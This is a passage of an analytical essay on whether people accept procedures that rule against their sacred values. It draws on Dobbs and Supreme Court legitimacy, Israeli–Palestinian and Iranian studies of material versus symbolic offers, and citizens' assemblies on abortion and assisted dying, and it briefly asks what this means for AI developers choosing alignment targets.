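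Average support rose from the first scenario to the second, fell when the mechanism contradicted the respondent's view, and fell further when the issue was abortion. Even on abortion, respondents on average agreed with six of the seven statements, all but the one about friends and family. Democracy was the most popular mechanism overall.

About 20% of respondents strongly agreed that abortion early in pregnancy is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. Most of those who did not consider it immoral said they would not change their minds even if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious. More than 80% of respondents thought they were unlikely to change their minds on a moral belief in the next ten years. Many respondents therefore endorsed methods whose results might contradict beliefs they expected to keep.

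The researchers describe the result as mild evidence that support for these mechanisms is robust. They point out that survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and because all seven statements were positive, this tendency would have raised measured support for every mechanism. This is especially worrying in the abortion scenario, where average support was closest to neutral and could have come from a modest bias. The respondents were also not representative of Americans, and nobody asked them about AI.

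Most respondents also expected the mechanisms to produce results somewhat closer to their own views. Those who expected this more strongly tended to support the mechanisms more, but the correlations were all below 0.5, and the researchers conclude that this expectation cannot explain all of the support. The correlations could understate its influence, though, because if nearly everyone expects to win, expectations vary too little to correlate strongly with anything, even if they are the main reason for everyone's support. In the third and fourth scenarios, respondents had lost, but they may not have taken that possibility seriously.

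To address some of these problems, the researchers planned a second survey with different wording and a different setting to see whether the result would change.

The wording of the statements poses a more basic problem, because someone can agree that good policy comes from democracy without promising to obey a democratic decision about abortion. The good future also makes losing unusually easy to accept, since if everyone were wiser and better informed than I am and disagreed with me, I would have reason to think I was mistaken. People who agree with the mechanism in that scenario may be imagining that they have been persuaded, whereas accepting a procedure means abiding by a decision one still thinks is wrong.

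Averages can also hide strong opposition from a minority. Suppose 70 out of 100 people mildly agree with a mechanism (+1 each) and 30 strongly disagree (−2 each). The average is (70 − 60) / 100 = +0.1, which indicates overall agreement, but those 30 may be the people who would campaign against the result or refuse to comply with it. The survey did not measure moral conviction, so it cannot show how people with strong moral convictions responded.

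### A real loss on abortion

The Supreme Court's June 2022 decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* was a defeat on abortion for many Americans. Before then, political scientists had mostly found that unpopular rulings did little damage to the Court's standing, partly because judges deliver them with robes, ceremony and other symbols of legal authority.

*Dobbs* considerably damaged support for the Supreme Court as an institution. Gibson (2025), in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, compares five surveys that used three questions to measure this support. The percentage of respondents who gave no supportive answers was 31.5% in July 2020 and 25.5% in March 2021. It rose to 45.0% in July 2022, just after the ruling, and was still 40.7% in February 2023. The small recovery in average support between the last two surveys was not statistically significant.

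Unlike these surveys, another study followed the same people over time, interviewing them before a draft of the ruling leaked, after the leak, and after the official decision. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How the Supreme Court’s Abortion Ruling Played*, Democrats' view of the Court's legitimacy fell after the leak and again after the decision, while more Republicans came to see the Court positively. Both groups had seen the same judges follow the same procedure. This split fits the account of Skitka and her co-authors, although party loyalty could produce the same pattern without any moral conviction. Support for legal abortion stayed at around 60% throughout, so the ruling did not persuade people of its conclusion either.

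Gibson measured how far people's views on abortion had moral content. In 2022, support for the Court depended strongly on a person's position on abortion in combination with the moral content of that position. By early 2023 this relationship had almost disappeared, although the moral content of people's views had not noticeably declined overall. Gibson suggests that abortion had become mainly a political issue for some people as the dispute moved to the states. Anger about *Dobbs* may also have become part of people's general opinion of the Court, which would explain why support stayed low after the link with moral content had faded.

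Support for the rule of law was the strongest predictor of support for the Court in 2023. Adding three measures of democratic values to Gibson's statistical model raised the share of variation it explained from 26% to 44%. This is the best evidence in favour of procedures, because it suggests that a general commitment to legal and democratic rules can sustain support for an institution after an unpopular decision. But people who were angry with the Court may have become less supportive of the rule of law as a result, and a single survey cannot show which came first.

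Gibson also asked about future rulings. The abstract of an earlier paper, which Election Law Blog reproduces, reports that if the Court restricted abortion rights further than it had in *Dobbs*, about half of Americans would either approve of the ruling or accept it despite disapproving. Acceptance among the losers must be lower than half, because this figure includes people who would approve. If 30% of Americans approved, for example, another 20% would accept the ruling despite disapproving, which is only about 29% of the 70% who disapproved. By contrast, nearly everyone would approve of or accept a reversal of *Dobbs*, which suggests that many of the ruling's supporters would tolerate losing it.

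These answers are also hypothetical, but people gave them after seeing what the Court could do. The proportion who would accept a further defeat is well below what the survey of reflection mechanisms might suggest. The comparison is inexact because the survey described wise and benevolent decision-makers, while appointments to the real Court were already bitterly contested, and some people may have rejected those particular judges without rejecting courts in general. Accepting a ruling is also a stricter test than agreeing that a method produces good policy.

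The survey therefore gives AI developers little reason to expect that people who endorse a procedure in advance will accept any verdict it produces on abortion. The Supreme Court lost much of its support despite two centuries of authority, and a company that trained a chatbot on the verdict of an expert debate would start with far less authority than the Court had.

Losers may be more willing to abide by a decision if they can try to reverse it. Opponents of *Dobbs* could take their case to state legislatures and voters, following the rules while still denying that the Court was right. Abortion opponents in Ireland lost a national referendum in 2018, after a long public process that included ordinary citizens. An AI developer could give losers a similar chance to reverse a decision by revisiting its alignment target on a fixed schedule and publishing how people can challenge it. To test whether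 that would satisfy people with strong moral convictions, researchers would have to let some of them lose.

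## Material offers and symbolic concessions in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict

A peace agreement between two peoples lasts only if enough people on both sides tolerate it. Negotiators often try to win support by adding something valuable to the deal, such as aid or a promise of security. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how such offers affect Israelis and Palestinians who hold the disputed land and rights sacred. The offers made these people angrier, but they were less angry when the other side also gave up something sacred.

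### Three versions of each deal

The researchers ran their experiments within surveys of three groups in the West Bank and Gaza, all with a great deal to lose in a settlement:

- 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, many of whom would have to leave their homes to make way for a Palestinian state
- 535 Palestinian refugees, who claim a right of return to the homes and lands inside Israel that they or their families lost
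- 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller Islamist ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad

All of these participants opposed compromise on the issues in the survey, and none had a professional interest in it, unlike the peacebuilders who joined an AI-assisted dialogue in 2024. Ginges and colleagues classed participants as *moral absolutists* if they rejected any trade for peace, however great the benefit to their own people. Of the settlers, 46% believed that the Jewish people must never give up part of the Land of Israel, which for them includes the West Bank. Among the students, 54% treated both Jerusalem and the right of return as sacred. More than 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return. The other participants strongly disliked compromise but did not rule it out.

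Each group considered two deals that would create a Palestinian state beside Israel. A randomly chosen third of each group read the deals with nothing added, which for absolutists were taboo trade-offs. Another third read the same deals with an added material incentive, and the rest read them with a symbolic concession from the other side.

| Group | Plain deal | Material sweetener | Symbolic concession |
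|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their right of return |
| Settlers | Israel recognises the right of return as historically legitimate but takes in no refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
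| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right of return | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees may settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel symbolically recognises the right of return as historically legitimate |
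| Students | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for ten years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for the wrongs done to them |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

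The symbolic concessions changed almost nothing in practice. Settlers had already read that Israel would take in no refugees when they learned that Palestinians would give up the right of return. Refugees likewise knew that the West Bank would belong to Palestine before they read that Israel would give up its right to it. Better material terms therefore could not explain any softening in their reactions to the concessions.

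### How people reacted

Participants reported their anger and disgust at the deal and answered questions about violent opposition to it. For some questions, they had to predict how many people on their own side would support violence, so the answers partly reflect their beliefs about others.

People who opposed compromise but did not hold the issue sacred became less angry and less supportive of violence when an incentive was added to the deal. Among absolutists, who did hold the issue sacred, the incentive increased both anger and support for violence. This was true of settlers, students and refugees, though too few refugees were non-absolutists to offer much basis for comparison. Absolutists reacted this way even when the incentive was a life free of war rather than money.

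In the West Bank and Gaza, people who said "never" reacted to a better offer in the opposite way from everyone else. This is stronger evidence of a sacred value than a questionnaire answer alone, because some of the people Baron and Leshner challenged gave up their "never" once they had thought of an exception. However, other differences between the two groups in the West Bank and Gaza, such as how religious they were, may also have affected their reactions.

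Symbolic concessions reduced anger or disgust among absolutists in all three groups. They also reduced support for violence among absolutist refugees and, less certainly, among absolutist settlers (p = 0.06). The main article reports no such reduction among students.

Ginges and colleagues report some of these effects as changes in odds, the number of people who react a certain way divided by the number who do not. Symbolic concessions multiplied the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by 0.25, the odds of intense anger and disgust among students by 0.518, and the odds that refugees would feel joy on hearing of a suicide attack by 0.519. If 20 in 100 people react intensely to the plain deal, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 0.25 leaves about 6 in 100 people reacting intensely, and multiplying them by 0.52 leaves about 11. These would be large reductions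 among the most hostile people, but someone can be less angry about a treaty and still vote against it, and the article's charts show differences from the average, not how many people would have accepted a deal.

In the symbolic version of the settlers' second deal, Israel recognises the legitimacy of the right of return and Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel. Refugees read about nearly the same exchange. Absolutists in both groups objected less to mutual recognition than to recognising the other side's claim and getting nothing sacred in return. This is the study's most hopeful result, although the two texts differed on an important point. The refugees' version mentioned a Jewish right to Israel rather than to the Land of Israel, which is larger.

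### Why money insults and an apology can help

Adding money to a deal changes what accepting it would mean. A refugee who gives up the right of return for peace can tell her children that she did it to end the killing. If the deal also includes $1 billion a year, her neighbours can say that she sold her grandparents' house. The more money the deal includes, the more it looks like a sale, which would explain why a larger offer can be less acceptable than a smaller one. The hospital administrator caused similar offence by hesitating over Johnny's transplant.

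Atran and Axelrod (2008), in *Reframing Sacred Values*, describe interviews from 2005 in which researchers asked families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers how much compensation society should pay a bomber's family. They found 10,000 dinars more acceptable than 100,000, and 100,000 far more acceptable than a million. A small payment could make up for a lost wage or a demolished house, but a large one would suggest that the bomber had died for money.

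A symbolic concession turns a taboo trade-off, which puts a price on something sacred, into something closer to a tragic one, in which both sides lose something sacred. Ginges and colleagues predicted that people would care about both sides losing equally, even when this brought them no practical benefit. The concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that the deal would be carried out peacefully and successfully. This counts against the alternative explanation that a concession makes the other side seem more trustworthy, so that people expect the deal to work.

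Money may become acceptable after an apology, because it can then count as part of making amends. In 1951 Israel badly needed funds, but it refused to discuss compensation from West Germany until the Germans publicly expressed contrition for the murder of European Jews. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer then acknowledged the Jews' "immeasurable suffering" in a speech to parliament, but maintained that most Germans had abhorred the crimes and taken no part in them. Atran and Axelrod consider this half-hearted, but it was enough to begin a reconciliation, and reparations followed.

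An apology can also fail. In 2004, US Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld apologised for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, but he blamed a few wayward soldiers, and many people in the Arab and Muslim world dismissed the apology as insincere.

Symbolic concessions are also difficult to make. The recognition that softened the refugees' reaction was the sacrifice required in the settlers' second deal. A mediator who asks Israel for "only a few words" about 1948 is asking some Israelis to give up a sacred value, and will probably have to ask Palestinians for words that are just as hard to say.

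### What leaders told the researchers

In February and March 2007, Atran, Axelrod and Richard Davis proposed similar trades to leaders of Hamas, its secular rival Fatah, and Israel. Mousa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, refused any peace without a right of return. When the researchers added substantial American aid for rebuilding, he refused more emphatically: "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He said that an Israeli apology would be important, but only as a beginning, because Palestinians had also lost houses and land.

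Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, was asked whether he would consider a two-state solution along the 1967 borders if all the main Palestinian factions recognised the Jewish people's right to a state. He replied "OK", but said that Palestinians would have to show they meant it by changing their textbooks, and that the border would have to keep Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles.

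The leaders reacted to money and symbols much as the public did, except that they saw a symbolic concession only as a way to open negotiations over land and security. But these interviews are weaker evidence than the surveys. Each leader heard several versions of the trade in turn and could see what the researchers were comparing. The leaders may also have wanted to seem both principled and reasonable to foreign academics. Atran accepts in *What Sustains Wars* (2025) that they may have been posturing and may have changed their positions since. Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, when Netanyahu was prime minister, so the interviews are a poor guide to what either leadership would accept now.

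### A newer sacred value in Iran

A value can become sacred in far less time than the millennia for which Jerusalem has been holy. Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009), in *Emerging sacred values*, found that some Iranians treated their country's nuclear programme as sacred and disapproved more strongly of deals that offered money to end it. That study left unclear whether they cared about nuclear energy or nuclear weapons, so the team ran a larger one, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010).

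The researchers recruited 1,997 Iranians online, asking 1,418 about energy and 579 about weapons. Participants counted as holding a sacred value if they said that Iran should not stop the programme however great the benefits. Only 14% said this about energy and 13% about weapons. Some participants read a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes. Others read the same deal with either $40 billion in United Nations funds for Iran or a threat of further sanctions if Iran refused.

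The $40 billion offer and the threat had similar effects, so Dehghani and colleagues analyzed them together. Among the minority who held nuclear energy sacred, adding money or a threat lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. It made no detectable difference among the majority, who were willing, at least in principle, to give up nuclear energy for some benefit.

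The evidence for the drop in approval is weak. Its p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only a change in the predicted direction, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.08. The rise in expected anger is better supported (p = 0.013). Money and threats did not backfire for nuclear weapons, but only 75 people held the weapons sacred. A direct statistical comparison also did not firmly establish that the effect differed between energy and weapons.

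The sample was also far from representative: 83% of participants were male, most were highly educated, and more than 40% lived outside Iran. People who held the programme sacred tended to be more religious and closer to the regime, which had long described nuclear energy as an inalienable right. Even a small minority like this can block a deal if it includes the negotiators. The majority had not ruled out an agreement, which a mediator would have missed by assuming that all Iranians held the programme sacred.

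### How far to trust these results

Participants in these experiments did not have to live with a deal or its rejection, so they could call a billion dollars an insult without consequence. Atran points to a more realistic case, in which researchers presented Gaza's settlers with the compensation that the Israeli government was actually offering them to leave. The settlers fiercely rejected it, and Atran reports that they became more willing to use violence against their own government. Yet when soldiers removed them in August 2005, there was a great deal of protest but little serious violence, so the settlers' anger, though no doubt real, did not predict their actions very well.

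Absolutists may also have been bluffing to get a better deal. But bargainers should be less angry when an offer improves, and absolutists were angrier. They might still have been performing for an audience, although anonymous survey answers are unlikely to influence a negotiation. They might also have suspected that a generous offer was a trick. Dehghani and colleagues checked for this in Iran by asking whether the deal was meant to mislead Iranians, and controlling for the answers did not change the results. The bargaining explanation is more convincing for leaders than for refugees and students.

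The data from 2007 are old, and some of the settlers lived in Gaza, where Israel has had no settlements since 2005. Overlapping teams did much of the follow-up research, including the studies of Iran and related work on Islamic law in Indonesia and a disputed mosque in India. This overlap matters because many of the reported tests are one-tailed and some of the effects are modest.

Other studies of Israelis also suggest that costs and benefits have limited influence. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* concludes from research on young Israeli Jews that support for violence has more to do with people's sense of meaning and justice than with what violence would achieve for them. In *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts*, information about the losses the conflict would bring had only a partial effect. A warning about a future threat to democracy could change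 the attitudes of non-religious Israelis. Democracy is a value rather than an ordinary good, so such a warning is closer to a tragic trade-off than an offer of money is.

### Surveys since October 2023

The best-known series of joint polls seems at first to contradict the backfire effect. *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2024), from the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research and Tel Aviv University, reports a survey from July 2024, nine months into the Gaza war. Tel Aviv University's summary of the poll, *The Palestinian-Israeli Pulse, September 2024* (2024), reports that 63% of Palestinians and 55% of Israelis opposed a detailed two-state package. The pollsters then tested incentives for each side, which raised support to a majority among both peoples.

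The package could gain majority support without any absolutists changing their minds. If the other 37% of Palestinians all supported it, about a fifth of its opponents would have to switch. The true proportion may be higher because some respondents were probably undecided, but those who switched could still all be people who disliked the package without holding anything in it sacred. The published summaries do not separate these people from absolutists.

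The kind of incentive also matters. In an earlier poll in the series, the Tami Steinmetz Center's *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse*, between a third and just over half of opponents changed their minds when offered measures such as recognition of their people's attachment to the land and its historic narrative. Others responded to the release of Palestinian prisoners or changes to Palestinian textbooks. None of these measures is a cash payment, and recognition resembles the symbolic concessions of 2007. When Tel Aviv University (2020) and its Palestinian partners tested incentives in pairs, three of the six pairs led a majority of Jewish Israelis to say they were more likely to support the package, but no pair had this effect on a majority of Palestinians.

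Atran, Rodriguez-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *How Gaza Sees the 2023–2025 War*, asked more directly about sacred values in face-to-face interviews with 500 people in Gaza in early January 2025, shortly before a ceasefire. Of these, 30% said they would not trade the right of return for peace on any terms; 20% said the same of Islamic law and 15% of national sovereignty. The 30% is far below the 80% of refugees in 2007, but this does not show that the value has weakened, because the earlier sample contained only refugees and the questions may have differed.

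The survey also shows that people can care deeply about something without holding it sacred. Only 15% treated sovereignty as something that could not be traded for anything, but 82% considered it significantly more important than their family's safety. When asked which solution was both acceptable and realistic, 48% chose some form of two-state solution and 47% chose the dissolution of Israel. Atran and colleagues base their claim that material offers backfire on their earlier research. The survey shows that sacred values survived 15 months of war, but it does not retest how people react to such offers.

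### What peers can change

A person's own community might influence what they will do for a sacred value, even if opponents cannot persuade them to give it up. Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, studied this among Pakistani men in and around Barcelona who supported Lashkar-et-Taiba, the militant group that carried out the 2008 Mumbai attacks. The researchers surveyed 146 men and identified 45 who endorsed jihadism and violence against civilians and were willing to advocate or use violence themselves. Thirty of them agreed to take part.

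Each man lay in a brain scanner and rated how willing he was to fight and die for six values he held sacred and six he did not. One statement was that nobody must ever caricature the Prophet Muhammad. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness averaged 6.61 for sacred values and 3.8 for the others. The researchers then showed the men invented ratings, which the men believed were averages for Barcelona's Pakistani community. Some were two points lower than the man's own rating.

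When the men rated the values again, they were less willing to fight and die for values where the community's rating was lower than their own. The researchers found no significant difference between sacred and non-sacred values in how much this willingness fell, even though the lower ratings provoked more outrage when the value was sacred.

Six months later, the researchers reached 18 of the men, whose sacred values had changed very little. The researchers did not ask again about fighting and dying, so nobody knows whether the lower ratings lasted. The results still suggest that someone can keep a sacred value and become less willing to kill or die for it. A dialogue that had this effect could be worth holding even if nobody gave up a claim to Jerusalem.

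The scans showed less activity for sacred values in areas of the brain that other researchers have linked to weighing costs and benefits. Hamid and colleagues argue that this rules out posturing, but that conclusion is too strong because these areas do many things and their link to any one kind of thinking is indirect. The sample was also limited to 30 men chosen for their extremism, with no comparison group. Niazi (2026), in *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, warns against extending the brain findings to identity fusion in people not selected for extremism. A settler or a refugee with no wish to fight might react to peers quite differently.

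A real mediator could not use invented figures, and accurate figures would help only if the community was less willing to fight than its most militant members believed.

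## Citizens' deliberation on abortion, assisted dying and religious schooling

A *citizens' assembly* is a body of ordinary people, chosen by lottery to mirror the population, who hear evidence, deliberate and vote on recommendations. An Irish assembly took up abortion in 2016 and a French one took up assisted dying in 2022. Both countries later changed the law in the direction most members had recommended. The assembly members spent months on their subject and knew that politicians might act on the result, whereas the groups of three in Buenos Aires had two minutes for each story. But a recommendation needs only a majority, so an assembly can succeed without bringing opponents closer together.

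### Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on abortion

In 1983 Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution. It acknowledged "the right to life of the unborn" with due regard to "the equal right to life of the mother" (Carolan, 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland’s Citizen Assembly*). The amendment ruled out nearly all abortions, and only another referendum could remove it.

*From Populist to Deliberative Constitutionalism*, from the Canadian research centre CIPS, traces the assembly on abortion to a political bargain. Fine Gael, the largest party after the 2016 election, promised the assembly to win the support of independents, which it needed to form a government. Side (2022), in *‘Changed Utterly’*, relays the suspicion that this put reform "on the long finger", an Irish expression for postponing it.

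A polling company recruited 99 members to match the population by age, sex, social class and region. Mary Laffoy, a Supreme Court judge, chaired their meetings, which took place over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017. Doctors and lawyers briefed the members, campaigners from both sides made their case, and women affected by the law described their experiences. Members also received submissions from the public and discussed the evidence in small groups with facilitators.

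The members of the Citizens' Assembly voted in the final weekend. *Ballot 1* asked whether to keep the constitutional article in full, and explained that voting would end there if a majority voted to keep it. Otherwise, each result would determine the next question.

| Ballot | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the article in full, or not | 87% voted not to keep it in full |
| 2 | Delete it, or replace or amend it | 56% voted to replace or amend it, 44% to delete it |
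| 3 | Let parliament legislate on abortion, or settle the matter in the constitution | 57% voted for parliament, 43% for the constitution |
| 4 | For which reasons abortion should be lawful, and up to what stage | 64% voted to allow it for any reason, most of them with a time limit |

TheJournal.ie's *Citizens' Assembly recommends abortion to be allowed* called the 87% vote "overwhelming", but members could have voted that way for very different reasons. One might have wanted no constitutional limit on abortion, and another only an exception for rape.

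The next two votes were much closer. Members who had wanted to keep the article probably preferred replacing it to deleting it, because a replacement might still protect the fetus. If they all voted for replacement in the second ballot, the other members were almost evenly split, with about 43% of the total vote for replacement and 44% for deletion. The members most opposed to change may well have decided what form it would take, but nobody can check this because the ballots were secret.

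On the fourth ballot, members' support for abortion depended on the reason for it. 99% would allow it when the pregnancy put the woman's life at real physical risk, 89% after rape, and 72% for social or economic reasons. Hot Press' *Citizens Assembly delivers verdict on 8th* notes that members also supported it for significant fetal abnormalities that were unlikely to be fatal.

Of the 64% who would allow abortion for any reason, 48% preferred a limit of 12 weeks, 44% preferred 22 weeks, and 8% wanted no limit. That means about 36% of the whole assembly opposed abortion on request, 31% wanted it up to 12 weeks, 28% up to 22 weeks, and 5% without limit. The median member was in the 12-week group, so if preferences were single-peaked, 12 weeks would have beaten every alternative, even though fewer than a third of members liked it best. The assembly could reach a limit this way without anyone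 changing their mind.

Changes to the ballot's wording and structure delayed the final vote, according to The University Times' *Citizens Assembly overwhelming endorses dramatic increase in abortion access* (2017). Afterwards, Laffoy promised members whose views had not prevailed that "we will have regard to them".

Two months later the assembly published its full report, with five additional recommendations based on members' personal opinions, according to TheJournal.ie's *Citizens' Assembly publishes additional recommendations on the Eighth Amendment*. They included better sex education, the same standard of obstetric care for all women, and more counselling during pregnancy. Someone who considers abortion murder could support all three, so they are probably the nearest the assembly came to common ground between the two sides.

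### From the assembly to the referendum

A committee of both houses of parliament considered the report in the autumn of 2017. It kept the proposal for abortion on request up to 12 weeks but rejected allowing abortion for non-fatal abnormalities or, as a separate right, on social or economic grounds. It also preferred to delete the Eighth Amendment without replacing it. The government instead asked voters to replace the amendment with a clause allowing parliament to regulate abortion, which was close to the assembly's recommendation.

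On 25 May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved the change. Since January 2019, Irish law has allowed abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

The assembly and the committee examined the same topic within about a year, so researchers could compare how they discussed it. Suiter, Farrell and colleagues analysed plenary sessions of both for *cognitive complexity*, roughly how far speakers recognise several aspects of an issue and connect them. They found that assembly members showed a deeper and more complex grasp of the subject. In the committee, politicians and expert witnesses adapted what they said to a more adversarial setting.

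This is good evidence that an assembly can discuss abortion at least as thoughtfully as a parliament does, but it is harder to know why. The assembly's members were chosen by lottery and, unlike politicians, did not have to face voters or party colleagues, so they might have reasoned in a more complex way even without five weekends of evidence and facilitation. People who reason in a complex way can also still disagree firmly. A woman who believes that a fetus has a right to life can come to understand the medical risks of a ban, the difficulties of prosecuting rape and the case for bodily autonomy, and still vote to keep the ban.

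The Irish process gave parliament a detailed set of options, with a majority for each, and gave every voter a say in the decision. The main campaign against the change conceded defeat the next day, but called the result a tragedy and promised to keep opposing abortion. Many opponents therefore accepted the procedure, unlike many Americans after the Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling. However, a third of voters had voted no, and their leaders' concession did not show that they had come to think abortion acceptable.

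### Whether the assembly changed minds

In early 2018, the organisers discovered that a recruiter had found seven replacement members through personal contacts instead of knocking on doors at random. The seven joined after the abortion votes, so they could not have affected the results.

A more serious worry is that committed opponents of abortion may have been less willing to join the assembly. Only 13% of members voted to keep the Eighth Amendment in full, while 33.6% of voters opposed its removal a year later. But someone who wanted a few exceptions could have voted against keeping the amendment in full and then rejected a referendum that would lead to abortion on request. The assembly's vote on allowing abortion for any reason is a better comparison, because the government had published its plans for a 12-week law before the referendum. Members supported it by 64% to 36%, very close to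 the referendum result of 66.4% to 33.6%.

Anti-abortion groups also complained about the evidence. *Citizens' Assembly recommends unrestricted abortion in Ireland*, by the British anti-abortion group SPUC, highlights witnesses from BPAS, which provides abortions in Britain, and the Guttmacher Institute, an American research organisation that supports abortion rights. Anti-abortion campaigners also addressed the assembly, so these two witnesses are not enough to establish bias.

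The close match with the referendum makes it harder to credit deliberation with changing minds. After five weekends on the question, members divided almost exactly as the public did, and most of the public had attended nothing similar. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote, though the true figure may be lower because people often forget that they once thought differently. Still, the simplest explanation is that Irish opinion had been changing for decades and the assembly revealed a majority that already existed. The assembly held its ballots only at the end, so the results cannot show how far members' opinions had moved.

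The process may have had more influence on politicians. Micheál Martin, who led the main opposition party and had previously opposed repeal, announced in January 2018 that he would support it, citing the evidence the parliamentary committee had heard. His change shows that a public figure can reconsider a position on abortion after hearing evidence. The assembly had also already shown that voters might welcome such a change, which would have made his decision easier.

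### France's convention on the end of life

French law already allowed doctors to keep some terminally ill patients sedated until they died, but prohibited *assisted suicide*, in which patients take a lethal drug themselves, and *euthanasia*, in which someone else administers it. Between December 2022 and April 2023, 184 people chosen by lottery spent nine weekends considering whether these rules needed to change.

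About 76% of those voting supported some form of assisted dying and 23% opposed it. Supporters disagreed about which form to allow. About 40% of the convention wanted to let patients choose between assisted suicide and euthanasia, while about 28% wanted assisted suicide, with euthanasia only as an exception.

The convention's final report set out the opponents' reasons as well as the majority's, and 92% of those voting adopted it. If the same people took part in both votes, at least 16% of them approved the report without having voted for its main recommendation, assisted dying. That is about two-thirds of those who had not voted for it. They could endorse the report because it described their objections fairly, much as opponents might endorse a statement from the Habermas Machine that records their disagreement. Getting that many people to accept an account of a dispute over killing is an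 achievement, but adopting the report didn't commit them to supporting assisted dying.

Members of both sides also wanted better palliative care, which became a separate bill in parliament. The National Assembly, the lower house, passed it in May 2025 with no votes against, and on the same day passed the bill on assisted dying by 305 votes to 199. If the two had remained a single bill, opponents of assisted dying would have had to vote against palliative care or accept something they considered gravely wrong.

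The deputies were more evenly divided after another year of debate. Corbet and Petrequin (2026), in *France's National Assembly gives final approval to assisted-dying bill*, report that the final vote, on 15 July 2026, was 291 to 241. Among deputies voting for or against, support had fallen from 61% to 55%, well below the 76% in the convention. Deputies were voting on a law with detailed conditions, which gave them more to object to than a general recommendation would have.

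The law allows adults with a serious and incurable condition to take a lethal drug in the presence of a health professional. The professional may administer it only if the patient physically cannot. This resembles the option preferred by 28% of the convention, not the one preferred by 40%. Blick's *La loi française sur l'aide à mourir entrera en vigueur* (2026) reports that the illness must also be terminal or advanced, and that the patient must be in unbearable physical suffering and able to make an informed choice until the last moment.

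The Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, upheld the law on 14 August, with reservations. RTL's *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions* (2026) reports that President Macron praised the decision as the completion of an exemplary democratic debate. Individual professionals could already refuse to take part, and Blick explains that the council extended this right to whole institutions if patients have a local alternative. Catholic groups had asked for this. Like the clause protecting doctors in the imaginary bargain between Clare and Paul, the right to refuse lets opponents keep out of an act they consider wrong without preventing others from choosing it, but it does nothing for someone who believes the act is wrong whoever performs it.

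The assisted-dying law was still not in force in late 2026. The government plans to apply it from January 2027, and Lombard (2026), in *Lois sur la fin de vie*, notes that both it and the palliative care law need considerable preparation. Robillard (2026), in *Un projet de décret détaille la procédure d'aide à mourir*, describes a draft decree from early December that clarifies pharmacists' right to refuse. Under the draft, the assisted-dying procedure ends if a patient asks for palliative care and cannot get it. This rule addresses the fear that people will choose death because they cannot get care, but it could leave some patients with neither palliative care nor assisted dying.

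The law's opponents have not changed their minds. The French Church called it a grave break with the accepted understanding of human life, and Pope Leo XIV criticised assisted dying repeatedly when he visited France in September. The head of the Fondation Jérôme Lejeune, which opposes the law, promised to challenge the decrees in the administrative courts. These opponents are contesting the law within the rules, so they have accepted the procedure for now, although they have not yet had to live under the law.

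### Catholic and Protestant parents in Omagh

Most children in Northern Ireland attend schools with few pupils from the other main religious community. In 2007, Protestants made up 1% of pupils at Catholic schools, and Catholics 4.9% of pupils at state schools, according to Participedia's *A Deliberative Poll on Education Policy in Northern Ireland* (2011). Pupil numbers were falling, and a government review recommended that schools share facilities. In January 2007, researchers asked for the views of parents around Omagh, where a bomb had killed 29 people less than nine years earlier.

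The researchers used a *deliberative poll*. They surveyed a random sample, invited the respondents to a day of discussion, and repeated the survey at the end. Participants read balanced briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts, but nobody asked them to reach a joint decision. James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed the method, argues in Peace Magazine's *The Magic Elixer of Democracy* that ordinary polls often record answers from people who have hardly thought about the subject.

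Luskin, O'Flynn and colleagues (2014) explain in *Deliberating across Deep Divides* that such a discussion might fail in a divided society because people may distrust the other side, refuse to listen, or dismiss its arguments as a cover for its own interests. Lim and Baron found a similar suspicion of opponents' motives among students with protected values.

Newcastle University's *Informing Education Policy in Northern Ireland* records that interviewers surveyed 565 parents at home, 250 said they were willing to attend the deliberative poll, and 127 came. The parents who came discussed the curriculum, cooperation between schools and between religious communities, and the ages at which children should change schools. The organisers' slides, *A Deliberative Poll on Education* (Newcastle University, Stanford University and Queen's University Belfast, 2018), show how support for various policies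 changed.

| Policy | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Junior and senior high schools | 40% | 58% |
| Keeping all existing types of school | 60% | 43% |
| Partnerships with the closest schools | 60% | 72% |
| Sharing facilities | 68% | 79% |
| Having pupils spend time in mixed classes | 79% | 80% |
| More integrated schools | 72% | 69% |
| A shared campus | 60% | 56% |
| Jointly managed schools | 58% | 53% |

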